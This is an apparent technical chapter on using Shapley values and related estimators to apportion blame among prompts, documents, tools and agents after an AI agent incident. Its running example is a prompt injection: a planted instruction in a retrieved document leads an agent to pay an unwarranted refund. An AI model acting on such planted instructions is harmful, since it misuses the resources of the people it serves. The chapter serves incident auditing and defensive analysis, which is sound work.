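*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares removal rules directly. The players are whole agents in a team, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The tasks come from four benchmarks: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed set of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench).

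The teams used four communication layouts. In the independent layout, the agents work alone. In the decentralised layout, they share their findings. The centralised layout adds an agent called the orchestrator, which hands out the work and writes the final answer. The hybrid layout has an orchestrator and lets the workers talk to each other. Each team had four to six agents, few enough to run every coalition and calculate exact shares.

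The researchers deleted an agent, used a separate model to simulate its absence, replaced the agent's model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, or gave the agent an improved prompt. The formula works for any change the investigator can switch on and off for each player, so it also covers the improved prompt, which is hardly a removal. The value v was the average success rate over 100 tasks, so the results describe how a team generally works. An audit would need the same calculation for a single run.

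In every centralised and hybrid team, deleting the orchestrator did more damage than deleting any other agent. Its Shapley value was between −0.16 and −0.34, where a negative score means that the change hurt the team. Replacing the orchestrator's model instead gave scores between −0.04 and +0.03, which suggests that the teams needed an orchestrator but that many models could fill the role.

Lu and colleagues measured how evenly the scores were spread using normalised entropy, which is 1 when all agents have scores of the same size and 0 when only one agent has a nonzero score. For centralised PlanCraft teams, it was 0.58 under deletion and 0.93 under model replacement. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because replacement had small effects overall (a median of 0.012, compared with 0.026 for deletion), and random noise around zero also looks evenly spread. The pattern was reversed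 in decentralised PlanCraft teams, where entropy was 0.71 under deletion and 0.47 under replacement.

The rankings also varied with the choice of substitute in a separate PlanCraft test of five smaller models, mostly among the less important agents. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent.

If a worker writes a harmful instruction and the orchestrator merely passes it on, deletion will probably still give the orchestrator a large share, which is a problem if the investigator wants to know what to repair. To test this, Lu and colleagues used different scores to choose one agent per team to receive an improved prompt. The average success rate was 44.2% when they chose by Shapley values under deletion, 49.1% when they chose by Shapley values for the prompt improvement itself, and 48.0% when they used a leave-one-out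 version of the prompt-improvement test. An investigator who already has a repair in mind should therefore use it as the removal rule.

### Asking a model to imagine the absence

Rerunning a team of agents for every coalition takes a lot of computation. One alternative is to have a model predict the results. In *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) had agents debate a question over several rounds, then told them to "rethink this question by disregarding the response" from one agent. Running a new debate without that agent uses a number of tokens proportional to the number of rounds and the square of the number of agents. The extra question needs only one round, and its token use is proportional to the number of agents.

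The researchers used GPT-3.5 and a weaker model, both from 2023, and mainly checked whether an imagined absence moved accuracy in the same direction as a real one. When they left out a strong agent, the group's answers moved in the right direction in six of nine settings.

Lu and colleagues had a separate judge model read the record of the full team's work and predict whether the task would still succeed without certain agents. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success for teams that actually failed. They also compared the predicted and real values of all coalitions using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In centralised PlanCraft teams, R² ranged from −12 to −39 across four judge models, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller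 GPT-5-mini. Having the judge follow a rubric, revise its prediction or vote over several attempts did not fix the problem.

The judges did better in some settings. In independent programming teams, only the Coder agent can write the solution, so every team without it fails. The judges mostly predicted this, with R² between 0.79 and 0.96. They also often ranked coalitions roughly correctly even when their absolute predictions were poor, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 in centralised PlanCraft teams. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.) But in hybrid PlanCraft teams the correlation was close to zero. An investigator can't tell which case applies without running the real coalitions.

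One likely reason for the errors is that the judge's prompt still includes the removed agents' full transcripts, labelled as removed, and the other agents' messages may respond to them. *Explaining by Removing* requires that a coalition's value not depend at all on the removed inputs. By that standard, blurring an image is only a partial removal, because a large object such as a mountain is still visible. An instruction to ignore an input also falls short, because the input is still in the prompt. Imagined removal cost $27 for all the PlanCraft coalitions in the four layouts, compared with $705 for real deletion. Its predictions could help auditors choose which coalitions to run first, but an audit shouldn't report them as values of v.

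### Coalitions that could never have occurred

In the earlier example, an agent finds a planted document through its search tool. Here the tool and the document are players in the same game. The refund happens when both are present, but not when both are absent or when only the tool is present. The fourth coalition, the document without the tool, can't occur in the real system because the agent has no other way to get the document.

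The tool's share is 0.5 or 0, depending on how the investigator handles the coalition that contains the document but not the tool, which could never have occurred. The investigator could give this coalition a value of zero, because no refund would result. That makes it an AND case, and each component gets 0.5. If the investigator instead pastes the document directly into the agent's input, the refund happens without the tool, so the document gets 1 and the tool gets 0. The shares are the same if the investigator rules out the coalition, because the only joining order left is the one in which the tool comes first.

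In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) assign a value of zero to any coalition of agents that cannot trade, without running it. Their stock-trading team has three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader that makes the decisions. A coalition can trade only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 coalitions to run. The researchers also reuse an agent's output whenever it has the same inputs in two coalitions. Together, these shortcuts reduce the number of model calls from 448 to 73, and the researchers report the same shares as in the full calculation.

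Zero is a questionable value for a team that can't trade. Xia and colleagues measure v by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of the returns. The ratio is negative when a team does worse than the risk-free rate, so a team that can't trade scores better than one that loses money. Suppose all 49 working teams had a Sharpe ratio of −1. The formula would then give the trader a share of −0.64 and each of the other six agents −0.06, although every working team did equally badly. *HiveMind* rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest share, so it would rewrite the trader's prompt.

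In an audit, v is the probability of harm, and zero is often the correct value for a broken agent, because an agent that can't run can't pay a refund. But the components' shares then include credit for keeping the agent running. Lu and colleagues likewise object that assigning zeros can conflate an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system working.

Li and colleagues instead exclude coalitions in which a part of an agent skill lacks another part it needs. In their method, SkillSV, a program applies nine rules to find these dependencies between parts, called units. For example, a unit that links to a file needs that file, code that uses a symbol needs the unit that defines it, and the later rows of a table need the header. An instruction to run a script can be in a coalition only if the script is there too. Otherwise, the test would measure how the agent copes with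 a broken document.

An investigator could write similar rules for a trace. A tool's output would need the call that produced it, and a reply would need the message it answers. But some of these links are easy to miss. Li and colleagues call three of their nine rules surface heuristics, such as assuming that a line ending in a colon introduces the items below it. In a trace, an agent may act on a document it read twenty steps earlier without mentioning it.

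### Content and length

Deleting text also shortens the input, which can affect a model's performance regardless of the text's content. Li and colleagues separate the two effects by computing each unit's share twice, once with absent units deleted and once with them replaced by neutral filler of the same length. The share with filler is the unit's content value. The share with deletion is its net effect, and the difference between the two is the effect of the unit's length.

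Suppose a rule has a share of 0.05 when it is replaced with filler and 0.03 when it is deleted. Its content raises the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points, but its length lowers it by 2, so an editor should shorten the rule rather than remove it. This assumes that the filler affects the agent only by taking up space. If the filler also confuses the agent, the harm from that confusion is counted as harm from length. Li and colleagues applied both removal methods to only one of their four benchmarks, OfficeQA, which asks questions about business documents. The harm from length there was measurable but much smaller than the effects of deletion.

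Using two removal rules also doubles the number of runs. For a skill with 50 units, Li and colleagues consider 10 joining orders, each of which passes through 51 coalitions, and test every coalition on 40 tasks. With both rules, this takes 2 × 10 × 51 × 40 = 40,800 runs. Their shortcut is to draw 8 of the 40 tasks for each joining order and use the same 8 for every coalition in it, so that differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. They also stop adding units once the success rate is within 5 percentage points of the full skill's. In their experience, this leaves about a fifth of the intermediate coalitions, and their formula then gives about 1,860 runs.

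SkillSV recovered the redundant pair, the complementary pair, the harmful unit and the unit with no effect in test skills with planted units whose roles were known. On real skills, its shares added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured benefit of the skill's content, while leave-one-out scores added up to between −10 and 4.4 times the benefit. SkillSV's shares should add up to roughly the benefit, because marginal contributions add up to the total along every joining order, as in the refund example. A total close to the measured benefit shows that the sampled tasks were representative and the early stopping did little harm, but it can't show that the right units got the credit.

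A better test removed the units with the lowest shares first and measured performance on new tasks. Over the four benchmarks, agents kept more of their performance when units were removed in the order given by SkillSV than in the order given by leave-one-out or a judge model, or in random order. In another test, a model used the shares to rewrite the skills. The new versions averaged 69% of the original length, and success fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this lossless, but the uncertainty is large. For the mathematics skill, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 4.8.

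### When leave-one-out gives the same ranking

Lu and colleagues are more favourable to leave-one-out. Its agent rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on the removal rule, while Shapley values used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens. Success rates were almost identical when the researchers changed agents in the order each method recommended.

The agreement depends partly on having one indispensable agent, which both methods easily rank first. When Lu and colleagues kept that agent in every coalition and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average. On WorkBench, two agents have the same role, handling customer records and email, so removing either one changes little. In the two layouts without an orchestrator, the correlation under deletion was only 0.50 and 0.10. Prompts and documents often contain redundant information,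 so agents with overlapping roles are probably a more relevant case for most audits than a team of specialists with separate jobs.

The study also compared the Shapley value with the Owen value, which accounts for predefined groups, and the Myerson value, which accounts for which agents can communicate with each other. Average rank correlations among the three ranged from 0.76 to 1.0. Much of this agreement is automatic because, in Lu and colleagues' setup, the Myerson value equals the Shapley value in every layout except the centralised one, and the Owen value equals the Shapley value whenever there is no orchestrator. In the centralised layout, the Myerson value sometimes differed from the Shapley value, with a correlation of only 0.37 for model replacement in PlanCraft teams.

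### Changing the outcome

Even with a fixed removal rule, the shares depend on which outcome v measures. Lu and colleagues showed this on MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system in which agents act as a triage doctor, specialists, a lead physician and reviewers. They replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 in one role at a time and measured the effect on two sets of questions, one about diagnosis and one about medical ethics. These are leave-one-out scores, but Shapley values depend on v in the same way.

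The agents' rankings on diagnosis and ethics were nearly the reverse of each other. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement. The safety reviewer was an exception, because replacing its model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08. The diagnosis test had only 100 questions, so a difference of 0.010 is one question, and the agents' exact order on that test may be largely noise.

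The scores still helped identify a useful change: replacing the models used by the specialists, the triage doctor and one of the reviewers raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without lowering diagnostic accuracy. But deleting three agents instead, again in the order of their ethics scores, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An investigator who tries several outcomes and removal rules could therefore find a combination that assigns blame to almost any component. Investigators should choose the outcome and removal rule before computing any shares, and publish both with the results.

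## How many reruns does it take, and how precise are the results?

Once the investigator has chosen an outcome and a removal rule, every coalition has a definite value, which can be measured by rerunning the agent. The number of coalitions doubles with each added component, so the work of computing exact shares grows exponentially. Estimating the shares takes far fewer reruns. For twenty components, about 28,000 reruns are enough to put every share within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence, whereas an exact answer requires the values of more than a million coalitions. This is still a lot of reruns for one incident, and 0.1 is a sizable error for a share.

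### Exact shares

To find v(S), an investigator usually has to run the agent with S in place, because reading the agent's code isn't enough. Computer scientists call a function like this a black box and count the queries made to it. Here, each query tests one coalition. Computing exact shares for n components takes all 2ⁿ queries, because the value of every coalition affects the result.

Suppose the investigator in the refund example tested seven of the eight coalitions and guessed that D and T together lead to a refund 40% of the time. If the real rate were 70%, the correct shares for D and T would each be 0.05 higher and P's would be 0.10 lower, but the investigator couldn't detect the mistake from the other seven results. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, use a more extreme case. If v is zero for every coalition but one,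 the members of that coalition have nonzero shares, but anyone who hasn't tested it sees the same results as if all the shares were zero. A proof in *Local Shapley* (2026) relies on the same idea, that no algorithm can distinguish two games that differ only at a coalition it hasn't tested, however it picks its tests.

With many components, though, a single coalition has very little influence on the results. If a coalition of ten out of twenty components went from never causing the harm to always causing it, each component's share would change by 1/1,847,560, or about half a millionth. An investigator can therefore skip most coalitions at random and still get a good estimate, but not the exact answer.

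Exact shares can be hard to compute even when v(S) can be calculated without experiments. In a parliament, for example, a list of seats and a majority threshold are enough to calculate v(S), but *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) cites a proof that computing exact shares in voting games of this kind is #P-complete. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many groups of parties have exactly 51 seats. #P-complete problems are among the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves one quickly in every case. #P-hard problems are at least that difficult. *Verified SHAP* (2026) cites a #P-hardness result for explaining the outputs of neural networks. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) proves #P-hardness for some versions of a much simpler model, which predicts from the most similar past examples.

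Other descriptions make the calculation easy. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact shares can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees, under certain assumptions about the data, and *MaxShapley* needs little more than sorting. Some of the estimators described below use this by fitting a model with easily computed shares to the rerun results.

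Hardness results are about computing time, so better algorithms can change how much they matter in practice. But the need for 2ⁿ queries doesn't depend on any assumption about computing speed, and better algorithms can't remove it, because the result of a rerun is unknown until someone does it.

### Random joining orders

The Shapley value is an average over joining orders, so the investigator can estimate it from a random sample of orders, a method called permutation sampling. For each order, the investigator reruns the agent once with every component clean and again after putting back each component in turn, which takes n + 1 reruns for n components. Each rerun scores 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A component's contribution in that order is the score just after it is put back minus the score just before, which is 1, 0 or −1. A single rerun gives a very poor estimate of the probability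 of harm, but the errors average out over many orders.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of orders. If m independent measurements all lie within a range of width r, the probability that their average misses the true mean by e or more is at most 2·exp(−2me²/r²). Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) apply this bound to a single share in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, and note that the same random orders can be used for every component. Here the measurements lie between −1 and 1, so r is 2 and the bound becomes 2·exp(−me²/2).

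With n components, the probability that at least one share is off by e or more is at most n times as large, a step that *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) includes in its own bound. Setting 2n·exp(−me²/2) equal to an acceptable risk d and solving for m gives the number of orders:

m = (2/e²) × ln(2n/d)

For 20 components, a risk of 5% and an error of 0.1, this is 1,337 orders of 21 reruns each, or about 28,000 reruns. If a rerun takes a minute and costs ten cents, that is $2,800 and almost 20 days of agent time, which the investigator can split between many copies of the agent. Halving the error to 0.05 takes four times as many orders, or about 112,000 reruns.

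The advantage over testing every coalition depends on the number of components:

| Components | Every coalition once | 1% of coalitions once | Random orders (error 0.1, risk 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 13,189 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,486 | 28,077 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 10.7 million | 43,989 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 11 billion | 60,516 |

Testing a fixed fraction of the coalitions, as *AgentSHAP* does, reduces the number of reruns, but that number still doubles with each added component, even if the fraction is only 1%. With random orders, each added component makes every order one rerun longer and barely changes how many orders the investigator needs.

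With ten components, it makes more sense to test all 1,024 coalitions, because 13,189 reruns would be enough to test each one about 13 times. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 components.

#### Guaranteed and typical errors

The formula covers even an agent whose results vary as much as possible, but most agents' results vary less. Suppose a component has no effect in an agent that causes the harm half of the time. Two successive reruns then give different results half of the time, and the usual normal approximation suggests that about 190 orders are enough to estimate the component's share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738.

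Maleki and colleagues object to the normal approximation because it is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and its error for a finite sample is unknown. However, Bachrach and colleagues found in simulated voting games that random sampling was typically much more accurate than guaranteed. An audit could reasonably report the approximate interval if it also gives the guaranteed one.

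An error of 0.1 is large compared with the shares being estimated. The probability of harm can't exceed 1, so the shares of 20 components add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.05. An estimate with an error of 0.1 can identify one or two dominant causes, but it can't rank the rest. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.01 would take about 2.8 million reruns, more than the number of coalitions.

The guarantee also requires the investigator to draw the orders at random. Bachrach and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can match the accuracy of random sampling with a polynomial number of queries, because any fixed list of coalitions could miss an agent's unusual behaviour entirely. Their proof is for the Banzhaf index, a close relative of the Shapley value that weights every coalition equally. An investigator who picks the most interesting coalitions by hand may learn a lot from them,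 but can't apply this error bound to the resulting shares.

### Getting more from each rerun

Researchers have found several ways to improve on purely random orders. The simplest is to follow each order with its reverse. In the refund example, the order P, D, T gives P, D and T changes of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the reverse order gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The averages are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, which are the exact shares, from only two of the six orders. As *Shapley Values* (2025) notes, this works whenever no interaction involves more than two components, and the refund example has none that do. (The investigator still has to repeat the reruns to measure each v accurately.)

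Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. They match each coalition with its complement, which contains all the other components. P's share, for example, is a sum of differences between complements:

1/3 × [v(all) − v(none)] + 1/3 × [v(P) − v(D and T)] + 1/6 × [v(P and D) − v(T)] + 1/6 × [v(P and T) − v(D)]

With the values from the example, this is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.117 − 0.017 = 0.30. Only the differences matter, so if v(P) and v(D and T) both rose by 0.2, no share would change. Testing both members of a pair cancels the noise that whatever they have in common would otherwise add. In Musco and Witter's tests of a related method, pairing cut the squared error to about a quarter or less at every sample size.

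Pairing samples doesn't always reduce the error, because the same number of reruns then gives fewer independent samples. *Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing reduces the error of its own estimator.

#### Choosing the coalitions

A random sample of orders may happen to put a component near the start too often. Maleki and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which groups a component's marginal contributions by the size of the coalition it joins and samples each group separately. It works best when contributions within a group are similar.

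Liu and colleagues use groups like these to value the steps of an agent skill. Their method favours groups where the results vary most or where it has few results. It also favours coalitions that differ by one step from many already tested, because each of these neighbours gives another marginal contribution without another run. In a trial with ten steps, 99 coalitions produced 206 marginal contributions, compared with 130 from random orders.

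Three skills, with 9 to 11 steps each, were small enough to calculate exact shares for comparison, which took 512 to 2,048 coalitions. The new method was limited to 3n² coalitions, where n is the number of steps, or 243 to 363 for these skills. At small budgets it was more accurate than the other estimators. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates are biased, because it deliberately samples some groups more than others, and they recommend it for ranking steps. An auditor who reports numerical shares needs to know how large that bias might be.

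*llmSHAP*, by Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), describes a method that needs fewer reruns. It slides a window along the list of components, computes shares within each window while keeping everything outside it in place, and averages the results. For 20 components and a window of three, this takes at most 144 coalitions. The paper shows that the shares can violate efficiency and symmetry. In an audit, the method can also miss a planted instruction that appears in two documents. If the documents are too far apart in the trace to share a window, one is always in place when the method removes the other, so both get a share of zero, as they would from leave-one-out.

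#### Fitting a model to the results

Regression methods such as Kernel SHAP use each tested coalition to estimate every share at once. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP improves on Kernel SHAP by first picking a coalition size, with every size from 1 to n − 1 equally likely, and then testing a random coalition of that size. Kernel SHAP tests very small and very large coalitions more often.

Musco and Witter prove that the number of coalitions needed for a nearly optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of components. On eight standard datasets, their method, Leverage SHAP, had on average half the error of the best available version of Kernel SHAP. But a nearly optimal fit doesn't guarantee accurate shares, because the fitted model treats the components' effects as separate. The errors grow with the strength of the interactions in v, and strong interactions are a main reason to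 use Shapley values in an audit.

Newer methods try to include the interactions. RegressionMSR fits a set of decision trees to the results, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and corrects them using the differences between the trees' predictions and the measured values. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses decision trees to find the most important interactions and adds them to a regression. It needs only interactions between odd numbers of components, because the others cancel out when it pairs coalitions.

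Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on ordinary machine-learning models, testing about 100 coalitions per component. The table shows how many times smaller each method's squared error was than that of random orders. Random orders would need about eight times as many reruns to make their squared error eight times smaller, because that error is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

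| What the model does | Components | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the sentiment of film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Classifies images (neural network) | 16 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Makes predictions from cancer data (decision trees) | 30 | 3 | 0.4 | 26 |
| Makes predictions from health survey data (decision trees) | 79 | 6 | 15 | 60 |

The gains are large but vary a lot between tasks. On the cancer data, RegressionMSR did worse than random orders. OddSHAP also needs at least ten coalitions per component to model any interactions.

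Another method in the comparison saves reruns by assuming that no interaction involves five or more components. It was extremely accurate for several of the tree-based models. Its squared error was about three times that of random orders for one neural network and about four times for the other, and Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions between many components remain active in such networks. Language models are also neural networks, so this assumption is risky for an audit.

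#### The limit set by noise

All these benchmarks use models that give the same answer every time, whereas an agent may cause harm in one rerun and not in the next. If it causes harm half the time, the result of a single rerun, scored 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Musco and Witter added random noise to v and found that Leverage SHAP remained more accurate than Kernel SHAP when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1. At 0.5 and above, the two were about equally accurate, and Leverage SHAP was sometimes slightly worse. The comparison with agents is rough because the models' outputs were not all probabilities, but it suggests that a better estimator helps much less when the investigator tests each coalition only once. Averaging 25 reruns per coalition reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1.

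Even comparing two coalitions, with and without one component, takes many reruns. If the harm occurs about half of the time, estimating the difference in its probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 770 reruns of each coalition. Leave-one-out with 20 components would need about 16,000 reruns to reach this precision for each score. The choice of coalitions can't remove the random variation between reruns, so the savings in the table are probably larger than an audit could expect.

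### Caching and randomness

An investigator can save reruns by caching, which means storing the result for each coalition and reusing it wherever the formula needs it. Naudot and colleagues examine how caching affects the Shapley axioms. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms, with the symptoms as players. As in *AgentSHAP*, a coalition's value was the similarity between the model's answer for that coalition and its answer for the full list. With ten symptoms, the calculation needs 10,240 answers without caching and 1,024 with it.

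Caching also guarantees efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, because each coalition keeps one value throughout the calculation. Without caching, efficiency can fail. Suppose the agent pays a refund in one rerun with only the loose prompt, P, in place and refuses in another. If the investigator uses the first rerun to calculate what P adds on its own, P gets full credit. If the investigator then uses the second to calculate what D adds to P, and the agent pays with both in place, D also gets full credit and the calculation counts the same effect twice.

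But Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. In the refund example, caching one result for each of the eight coalitions would give shares that add up perfectly but are often badly wrong. P's true share is three times T's, yet P would come out ahead in only 47% of such audits. The two would tie in 43%, and T would come out ahead in 11%. The cached numbers would not reveal the error, and going through all six joining orders would not help, because every order would reuse the same eight results.

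It is better to define v as the probability of harm and treat each rerun as one noisy measurement of it. Naudot and colleagues write that averaging several answers per coalition makes the shares more stable but doesn't restore efficiency. That is correct if the investigator collects new answers each time a coalition appears in the formula, as their uncached algorithm does. Permutation sampling avoids this problem because it uses each rerun both as the "after" for the component that has just joined and as the "before" for the next one, so the intermediate results within an order cancel out.

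For example, suppose that in the order P, D, T, the agent first pays the refund when D is added and still pays when T is added. D gets 1, and P and T get 0. In the order D, T, P, suppose the agent first pays when T is added but refuses when P is added, so T gets 1, P gets −1 and D gets 0. The averages are −0.5 for P and 0.5 each for D and T. These are poor estimates, but their sum, 0.5, equals the refund rate in the two reruns with all three present minus the rate of zero in the two with none. As the number of orders grows, the sum approaches the true v(all) − v(none).

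Fresh reruns also let the investigator calculate a valid margin of error. Each order then gives an independent measurement of every share, and the spread of these measurements reflects both the choice of orders and the agent's randomness. If the investigator instead caches one result per coalition, every order starts and ends with the same two results. An error in either one affects all the orders in the same way, so the spread is too small and the margin of error too narrow.

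With only a few components, the investigator can instead rerun every coalition many times and use each coalition's average result throughout the calculation. The shares then add up to the total effect, and the variation between reruns shows how uncertain they are. In the refund example, 100 reruns of each coalition, or 800 in total, would give each share a 95% margin of error of just under 0.05. An audit could then conclude with some confidence that the planted instruction contributed more than the prompt, and that the tool output had a real but small effect.

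#### Models that change

The investigator should rerun the agent with the settings from the incident, including the model's temperature. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable next token, which removes the randomness but changes the agent under investigation. Suppose that at temperature zero the refund agent always did what it usually does at its normal setting. The 40% refund rate for D and T would become zero, so the agent would pay only when both P and D were in place. P and D would then get 0.5 each, and T would get zero. Liu and colleagues used temperature zero in their experiments, which is reasonable for comparing estimators.

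Setting the temperature to zero may not make the results repeatable when the model runs on a provider's servers. A server usually processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and a single changed token early in a run can lead the agent to call a different tool. Naudot and colleagues also tested their methods at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and they put "deterministic" in quotation marks when describing that condition.

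The provider may also update the model or the software around it during an audit that lasts several weeks. If the investigator finishes all the reruns of one coalition before starting the next, an update halfway through can look like the effect of a component. Completing one joining order at a time spreads the coalitions more evenly over the period, so an update is less likely to skew the result for a particular component. Recording the date and model version of every rerun lets the investigator check for a sudden change.

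Providers eventually withdraw old models. If the version from the incident is gone, the investigator can rerun the agent with a successor, but the shares will describe the successor's behaviour. More reruns will make those shares more precise but no more relevant to the original agent. A sensible first check is to run the successor with every component as it was in the incident. If the harm almost never occurs, there is almost nothing to divide among the components, and the investigator will have to rely on the original trace.

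## Does the order in which components act change the shares?

Order can mean three things in an audit. The first is the joining order, the hypothetical order in which an investigator adds components to a coalition. The Shapley value averages over every possible joining order. The second is the order in which steps actually happened in the run. In the refund case, the agent read the planted document before it looked up the customer's order, and in many runs a tool call happens only because of an earlier step. The third is the position of text in the model's input, which can matter because a model may act differently on the same documents in a different arrangement.

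The standard formula does not account for sequence or position, because v(S) depends only on which components are in S. Researchers have proposed several changes to it, some of which alter the shares a great deal. Choosing between these changes partly means deciding what counts as a fair division of blame.

### One order or an average of six

In the refund example, the planted instruction (D) raises the refund rate by 0.2 if it joins first and by 0.8 if it joins last. Its share of 0.50 is the average over all six joining orders. But in the actual run, the loose prompt (P) was there from the start, the agent then read the document containing D, and the misleading tool output (T) came last, so an investigator could reasonably ask why the other five orders should count.

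The chronological order (P, D, T) gives P 0.1, D 0.6 and T 0.2. These numbers describe how the risk built up during the run.

The reverse order, T, D, P, gives P 0.5, D 0.4 and T 0. This is the same as starting from the full incident and repairing the components in chronological order. A strict prompt would have cut the refund rate from 0.9 to 0.4, and a clean document would then have cut it to zero, so repairing the tool output would have had no further effect.

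Both answers add up to 0.9 and use the same refund rates. They differ in how they assign the joint effects, mainly the 0.4 that P and D produce only together. In any single order, a joint effect goes entirely to whichever of its components joins last. Chronological order therefore gives the 0.4 to the document, treating the loose prompt as an existing condition that the attacker found. Reverse order gives it to the prompt, treating attacks as something the company should have expected. The Shapley value splits it equally. More reruns can't show which of these is right, because they would only measure the refund rates more precisely, and those aren't in dispute.

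### Ruling out some of the orders

An audit can average over more than one order without using all six. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed a version of the Shapley value for games with precedence constraints, where some players can join only after others. It averages each player's marginal contributions over only the orders that satisfy those constraints.

The refund example gives these shares under different constraints:

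| Allowed joining orders | P | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| P first, D and T in either order | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Only P, D, T | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| P last, D and T in either order | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only T, D, P | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

The investigator doesn't have to use constraints here, because clean versions make all eight coalitions possible. Constraints are more useful when some coalitions make no sense, which is why Li and colleagues use them for the parts of an agent skill.

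Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017), in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, criticize Faigle and Kern's value for giving nothing to a player that adds nothing itself, even if later players can't join without it. In the earlier example of an agent that finds a planted document through its search tool, the document therefore gets all the blame if the tool has to join first.

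The other weakness is that irrelevant players can change everyone else's shares. Suppose A and B cause a harm only together, so each gets 1/2. Add a harmless log entry that can join only after A. Only three orders are then possible, and A joins after B in one of them, so A's share falls to 1/3. With eight such log entries, it falls to 1/10. This could easily happen in an audit, because one early step in a trace may lead to dozens of harmless later ones.

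Algaba and colleagues instead divide each joint effect among the components that produce it, in proportion to a "power measure", a number for each component's strength in the network of constraints. The log entries then don't change the shares of A and B. But someone has to choose the power measure. If it gives every component equal power, the search tool and the document get 0.5 each, while a measure that counts only the last component to join still gives the tool nothing.

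#### Fewer coalitions to test

Order constraints can also reduce the number of coalitions to test. If twenty components form a single chain, only one order is allowed, and it passes through 21 coalitions instead of more than a million. If they form two separate chains of ten, there are 121 coalitions. The investigator still has to rerun the agent many times with each coalition to measure its value.

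Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove in *Beyond Shapley* that ordering constraints can make exact calculation feasible for some machine-learning models where the ordinary Shapley value is #P-hard. Their method groups the orders that put the same components before a given one, as the subset form of the Shapley formula does. When the dependencies form a tree, the number of groups stays small if the tree is shallow and has few branches. For more complicated networks, they use permutation sampling with allowed orders only.

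### Looking for root causes

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) brought the same idea into machine learning. Its method lets the user give each joining order any weight, as long as the weights add up to 1. The resulting shares satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry, so two components with identical effects can get different shares.

With asymmetric Shapley values, the user can favour "distal" causes by allowing only orders in which known causes join before their effects, or "proximate" causes by allowing only orders in which the effects join first. If the user knows nothing about the causes, all orders count equally and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, includes asymmetric values, but the user has to supply the causal ordering.

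Frye and colleagues tested the distal version on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. The network relied heavily on features such as marital status and working hours, which differ between men and women, so knowing a person's sex already provided much of the information those features would add.

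An investigator looking for a root cause would want the earlier component to get the credit, but that depends on the components carrying overlapping information. If the first component to join already supplies what a later one would add, it gets the credit for both. For example, if either A or B alone is enough to produce the outcome and A joins first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. When two components produce an effect only in combination, the later one gets the credit, so with A first again, A gets 0 and B gets 1.

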